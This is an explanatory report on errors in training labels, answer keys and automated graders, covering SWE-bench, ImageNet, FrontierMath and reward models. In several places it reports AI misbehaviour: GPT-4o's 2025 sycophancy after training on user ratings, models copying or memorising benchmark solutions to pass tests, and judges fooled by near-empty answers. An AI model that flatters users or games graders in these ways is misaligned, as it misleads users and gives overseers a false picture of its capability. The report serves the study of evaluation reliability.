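Training and test cases can also be similar because they share annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language datasets in which paid annotators had written the examples. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on most annotators' examples and tested it on examples from five other annotators. They did this for five such groups per dataset and compared each result with the result from a random split of the same size.

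| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Accuracy fell for every group in OpenBookQA, but results for the other datasets were mixed. The individual OpenBookQA figures are imprecise because each test had only about 40 to 130 questions.

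Accuracy may be lower on a new annotator's examples because that person writes harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that person's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. So few examples should not have helped that much if the questions were merely hard, so BERT had probably learned to use the annotators' writing habits. In MNLI the change was marginal, and difficulty seems to explain most of the variation between annotators there.

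These annotators left traces in the text because they wrote it, whereas graders who only mark existing answers leave their habits in the labels. A leave-one-grader-out split can reveal habits that one grader does not share with the others. But a lower score on a new grader's labels may mean either that the predictor learned the old graders' habits or that the new grader makes more errors. For example, if the old graders make random errors on 10% of cases and the new one on 20%, a predictor that is right on 95% of cases will match 86% of the old graders' labels and 77% of the new grader's. Reference labels for some of the new grader's cases would separate the two explanations.

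Developers of reward models can hold out prompts, raters, judges or the language models that wrote the answers. Keeping all comparisons for a prompt in the same split matters because preference datasets often use the same answer in several comparisons. Four answers to one prompt make six comparisons. If a random fifth of all comparisons go to the test set, there is about a 92% chance that the reward model has trained on both answers in a test comparison. If it has learned that answer A beats B and that B beats C, it can predict that A beats C without having learned anything about other prompts.

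Holding out all the answers written by some of the language models tests whether a reward model can score a newer model's output. This could matter because a judge in Zhou and colleagues' study caught most of a weak model's wrong answers but missed most of a stronger model's. Holding out a judge tests whether the reward model has learned that judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the human-labelled and GPT-4-labelled parts of RewardBench served a similar purpose.

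### A label that contains the input

Time-based tests can also fail because of how researchers construct the label. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used data on CRISPR-Cas13d, a system that cuts chosen RNA molecules in a cell. The researchers had no direct measure of how well the cutting worked, so they used a proxy label, the change in each RNA molecule's abundance between day 2 and day 7 in one human cell line, HEK293FT. The models had to predict this change from abundance on a single day.

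| Training input | Test input | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT, day 2 | HEK293FT, day 2 | 0.356 | 0.442 |
| K562 (another cell line), day 2 | HEK293FT, day 2 | 0.331 | 0.399 |
| HEK293FT, day 2 | HEK293FT, day 7 | −0.145 | 0.008 |

These figures are for ridge regression, a simple linear method. More flexible models also failed on day 7. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the input and the proxy label changes over time, which they call *supervision drift*.

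The design could produce the same pattern without any biological change. The label is *x*₇ − *x*₂, where *x*₂ and *x*₇ are the abundances measured on days 2 and 7. If *x*₂ is just *x*₇ plus an independent measurement error, the label is the negative of that error. RNA molecules with a high *x*₂ tend to have positive errors and therefore negative labels, so *x*₂ predicts the label. The error is independent of *x*₇, so *x*₇ does not predict the label.

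If the error makes up 22% of the variance of *x*₂, the correlation between input and label is −√0.22 = −0.47 on day 2 and zero on day 7. Shoeibi and colleagues measured rank correlations of −0.468 and −0.001. A linear model fitted on day 2 and applied on day 7 would have an R² of about −0.22 × 0.78 = −0.17, close to the −0.145 in the table. The match is imperfect because the same assumption gives an R² of only 0.22 on day 2. Real biological changes between the two days could also contribute.

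A difference in sequencing method could explain why the K562 measurements predicted the label as well, but random error in the HEK293FT measurements cannot. Both day 2 samples were measured with mRNA sequencing, which mainly captures messenger RNA, while the day 7 sample was measured with total RNA sequencing, which also captures other kinds. Any molecule that mRNA sequencing overcounts relative to total RNA sequencing would have a high abundance in both day 2 samples and a negative label. The label may therefore partly measure the difference between the two sequencing methods.

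Shoeibi and colleagues argue that leakage would have raised the day 7 score, which instead collapsed. But the collapse is relative to the day 2 score, which is higher because the input and label share a measurement. They also recomputed the labels so that no test molecule contributed to its own label. Ridge regression's R² then fell to 0.051 on day 2, −0.227 when they trained on K562, and 0.006 on day 7. Transfer between cell lines now failed too, so the original contrast between cell lines and days disappeared.

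The study therefore provides little evidence that predictors transfer better between cell lines than over time. A fairer test would take the input from one day 2 sample, calculate the label from a separate day 2 sample, and use the same sequencing method on both days.

### Costs of strict splits, and errors they cannot reveal

Strict splits discard a lot of data when each case is a pair. Suppose a developer reserves 20% of proteins and 20% of molecules for the test set. If the pairs are spread evenly, 64% have both members in training and 4% have both in the test set. The other 32% have one member in each set, so she has to discard them. Her test set is a fifth the size of one from a random 20% split of the pairs, so the standard error of the score is more than twice as large.

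The remaining test can also be unrepresentative. *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (2024) notes that many proteins in PDBbind appear with only one molecule, and very few with more than 100. A developer who holds out a common protein loses many training cases and gets a test dominated by that protein. If she holds out only rare proteins, the test omits the ones chemists study most. Repeating the split with different held-out groups shows how much the score depends on this choice.

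A split can reveal a grading error only if the error differs between the training and test data. For example, holding out one engineer's marks will expose her habit of rejecting unfamiliar notation if her colleagues don't share it. If they all do, every split by grader, topic or date will have the same mistake in training and test, and a predictor that copies it will be scored as correct.

The enzyme data may have a defect of this kind. Researchers had confirmed the true pairs by experiment, but nobody had tested the false ones. For each true pair, the dataset's makers chose three similar molecules and assumed that the enzyme does not act on them. If 4% of these assumptions are wrong, about 3% of all labels are wrong, and a perfect predictor would be 97% accurate on the test labels under any split that preserves these proportions. To find the actual error rate, someone would have to test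 a random sample of the assumed false pairs in the laboratory.

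## Audits of answer keys and graders in use

Researchers can estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong by having someone recheck them. Such audits have found error rates ranging from 0.15% to more than 40% of the cases in a test set. The rates are hard to compare because auditors choose cases in different ways. An auditor who checks only suspicious cases will find a higher error rate than the whole set has, and will miss any errors in the rest.

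### Errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They first had a model flag suspicious labels, using the method behind Cleanlab. For each flagged case, five crowd workers then chose between the original label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. In the two datasets with the most flags, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged cases.

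The workers confirmed about half of the flags. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. It was 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 5.9% for CIFAR-100, whose original labels Wei and colleagues used as the truth in their experiments.

These rates are lower bounds for the whole datasets because the workers saw only flagged cases. To estimate how many errors the flagging had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The sample included one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each class that had any. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, while the workers had spent 5. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Since 89% of all images were unflagged, the missed errors add about 14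 percentage points to the 5.8% of images in which the workers had confirmed errors, for a total of roughly 20%.

However, many of these errors are debatable. Nine of the 16 images fitted both the original label and the model's suggestion, usually because they showed more than one thing. The suggestion was clearly better for only 3 images. The error rate for ImageNet therefore depends heavily on whether an incomplete label counts as wrong.

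Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On these images, the corrections moved NASNet, a large network, from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

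They suggest that large networks learn the graders' habits more closely, which would raise their scores as the formula for shared errors predicts. But the correction method may have exaggerated the reversal. ResNet-50 suggested each corrected label and the workers accepted it, which favours ResNet-50 and similar models. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second on these images.

### Right code that fails its tests

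SWE-bench tests whether language models can fix bugs in real software. Each task gives the model a bug report from GitHub and the project's code, and the model writes a change called a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

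Many flaws survived this review. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks, and another team checked the flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.
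- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description had not asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A task with an unfair test is much more likely to end up in that group, so the figure does not apply to all 500 tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. If the engineers were right, this is a lower bound on the share of flawed tasks, since nobody re-examined the other 362.

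If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best reported score of 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. An overly strict test therefore lowers the score of a model that works out its own solution more than that of a model that has memorised the original fix.

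### Wrong code that passes its tests

OpenAI's audit started from tasks that a model had failed, so it was unlikely to find wrong patches that passed. Other auditors started from patches that had passed.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing patches of three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that programmers changed in the original fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each patch's behaviour with that of the original fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches.

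A patch can behave differently from the original fix and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Combining this with the failures on the existing tests, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches from the three tools were wrong and that the tools' scores were about 6 points too high. These estimates depend on the 77 patches being representative.

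Grading errors can change which tool leads a benchmark when scores are close. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, repaired the program that reads the test results, and reported that 169 wrong patches had passed. The leading tool had solved 55.0% of tasks and the second 54.2%, a difference of four tasks. After the corrections, the leader lost seven patches and the second tool lost three, which left them tied.

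*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found many more wrong patches by having a language model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. In one task, the correct fix had to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches failed the new tests, which also used passwords that were not text.

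The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading tools. The top tool's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Some of the rejected patches may have been correct. Yu and colleagues relaxed tests that were too specific to the original fix, but they used a majority vote of three language models to decide which alternative patches were equivalent to it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of simpler programming tasks in which only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed extended ones were wrong. If the same were true of the rejected patches, the share of wrong patches would be about 10%, close to Wang and colleagues' estimate for an earlier set of tools.

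### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks built in a similar way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter first examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Only those tasks went on to two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task before a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate lies between the two. It assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound, so the true rate could be higher. The engineers could also consult the filter's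 analysis after forming a first opinion, so their review was not fully independent of it.

An individual audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests. OpenAI used a broader definition that also includes tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

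A model can pass a broken task. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so the leading model failed only about 144 tasks and must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review counted as broken. Lax tests can account for about 30 of these passes. For the others, the model must have met a hidden requirement, either by guessing correctly or because it had seen the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

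FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, uses a different kind of grader, a program that compares answers with a key. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the benchmark with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems and that a thorough human review would follow. It released the result in June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this is a share of the whole benchmark.

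Wrong keys to open-ended questions almost always lower a model's score, because a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong key. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the errors are independent of the model's mistakes, then:

measured accuracy ≈ *A*(1 − *e*)

If 20% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves 60% of problems scores 48%, and one that solves 80% scores 64%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still leads. This is consistent with *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts on the news aggregator backlist, which reports that the corrections raised scores and left rankings broadly similar.

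Other flaws raise scores or affect only some models:

| Flaw | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key to an open-ended question | A wrong answer in a mathematics benchmark | Too low |
| Test demands an unstated detail | The name "get_annotation" | Too low, except for models that remember or guess the detail |
| Test omits a requirement | Passwords that are not text | Too high |
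| Model can look up the solution | Records of past changes in SWE-bench Pro | Too high |
| Label follows a habit that the model shares | Some ImageNet images | Too high for models that share the habit |

SWE-bench Verified has at least three of these flaws, so a developer cannot correct its scores by adding or subtracting one number.

### Error rates of automated checkers

A checker can misgrade an answer even when the answer key is perfect. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often this happens in four configurations of mathematics checkers. Xin used a program to rewrite 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer was certainly an error, so nobody had to judge the answers. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

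The next table gives the share of equivalent answers that each configuration accepted. The second column leaves out 2,000 answers that Xin made up to cover rare formats.

| Configuration | All answers | Answers from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Text, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX (a notation for formulas) | 79.9% | 84.1% |
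| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The last two rows show two settings of the same software, which gave different verdicts on half of the answers. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures with the LaTeX setting and 74% with the other. Much of the problem should therefore be easy to fix. The rates do not apply directly to language models' answers, because models add stray full stops and line breaks less often than Xin's program did.

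The checker in the second row never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of them. It also accepted some wrong answers, because its numeric comparison allows a difference of one part in 10,000. An error of one falls within this limit when the right answer is 10,000 or more, so the checker accepted every off-by-one answer in those cases and rejected every one when the right answer was smaller. The overall false-positive rate of 16% on off-by-one answers therefore depends entirely on how many of the right answers were 10,000 or more.

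Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept on average 86 to 93% of the correct answers that models write in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% in general science. They also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, can be much lower than this share of rejections. For example, if a checker accepts 700 answers, all correct, and rejects 300, of which 115 are correct, about 38% of its rejections are mistakes, but it has rejected only 14% of the correct answers (115 of 815).

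Language-model judges tend to err in the other direction. The table shows error rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey and the J calculated from them. The first two rows come from Cai and colleagues.

| Grader and task | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge, medical marking criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
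| Weak judge, scientific marking criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, partly on artificial wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

If these rates were the same for every model, the rule-based checker would give models with true accuracies of 50% and 90% scores of about 45% and 81%. The judge in the second row would give them 59% and 79%, half the true gap. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the pattern because it rejects many right answers and accepts few wrong ones.

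False-positive rates rise sharply when someone tries to fool a judge. In one study in the survey, researchers submitted inputs that contained no answer, only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a phrase that commonly opens a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted these inputs 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These rates are a poor guide to how judges handle ordinary answers, but they matter when the judge supplies rewards.

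Checkers built for a specific task can be much more accurate. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checker for each mathematical statement to test whether a proposed counterexample refutes it. One author judged 177 outputs by hand and confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. The paper gives a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. The false-positive rate used in this report, the share of wrong outputs that were accepted, would be 2 of 76, or 2.6%, if the sample had the same mix of acceptances and rejections as the outputs in general. With so few cases, the true share of acceptances that were wrong could be as high as 7%.

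### Health costs as a measure of health

The labels in all these audits were meant to measure the right thing, but some were wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a label that was accurate but measured the wrong thing. An American hospital used commercial software to choose patients for a programme of extra care meant for those with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

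The software worked well when judged by cost. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so a held-out test that used costs as labels would not have revealed a problem. The researchers compared the patients' health instead. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Doctors can only record conditions in people who see them, so the researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which showed the same pattern.

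The choice of label accounts for much of the difference. The researchers trained new predictors on the same patients and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This audit provides stronger evidence about cause than most because it includes a training run with a better label.

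It is less certain why Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers discuss poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and differences in how doctors treat patients as possible reasons, but their data could not separate these. They also did not measure how missing out on the programme affected anyone's health.

### User approval as a measure of quality

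In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when they were angry, mistaken or about to do something unwise. OpenAI described the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to this account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small share of users who were given the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release tests, and it decided to go ahead.

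These are OpenAI's statements about its own training and testing, and outsiders can confirm only that the model behaved as described and that the company withdrew it. OpenAI infers that the new reward weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included newer data, and OpenAI suggested that several changes may have combined to cause the effect. It did not publish a comparison that removed one change at a time, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues effectively isolated the effect of the label by changing only that.

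If the explanation is right, users' approval of flattery was an exploitable error, because the model could get more approval by flattering them more. The trial with users would then have been a poor safeguard, because it measured whether people liked the model, which is close to what the new reward measured. An answer that earned more reward than it deserved would probably have done well in the trial too.

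### Training effects and shared mistakes

A grader's error rate is often a poor predictor of how well a model trained on its labels will perform. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker, xVerify, that was far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved a trained model by only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards. In another study, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, yet training with it produced better language models. Accuracy did predict the outcome at the extremes in a third study, where judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than it was before training and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

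An audit before training can also miss errors that become more common as the model learns. One group used a weak judge to reward medical answers according to a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. Measuring how such errors affect the model requires a second training run on corrected labels, like Zhu and Kang's for database queries.

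Auditors also miss mistakes that they share with the grader. Suppose a grader mislabels 100 of 1,000 cases and the auditor would make the same mistake on 40 of them. If the auditor makes no other mistakes, the audit will put the error rate at 6% instead of 10%. Adding auditors with the same training would give the same result. The error rates for medical and scientific criteria in the table above may be too low because the researchers compared the weak judge with a panel of stronger language models, which may make some of the same mistakes.

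Checking a random sample of unflagged cases can reveal what an automated filter missed, as it did for ImageNet, but finding mistakes that the human reviewers also make requires a different source of evidence. Xin knew the correct verdict from how the program had constructed each answer, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared the predicted costs with blood tests instead of more billing records.
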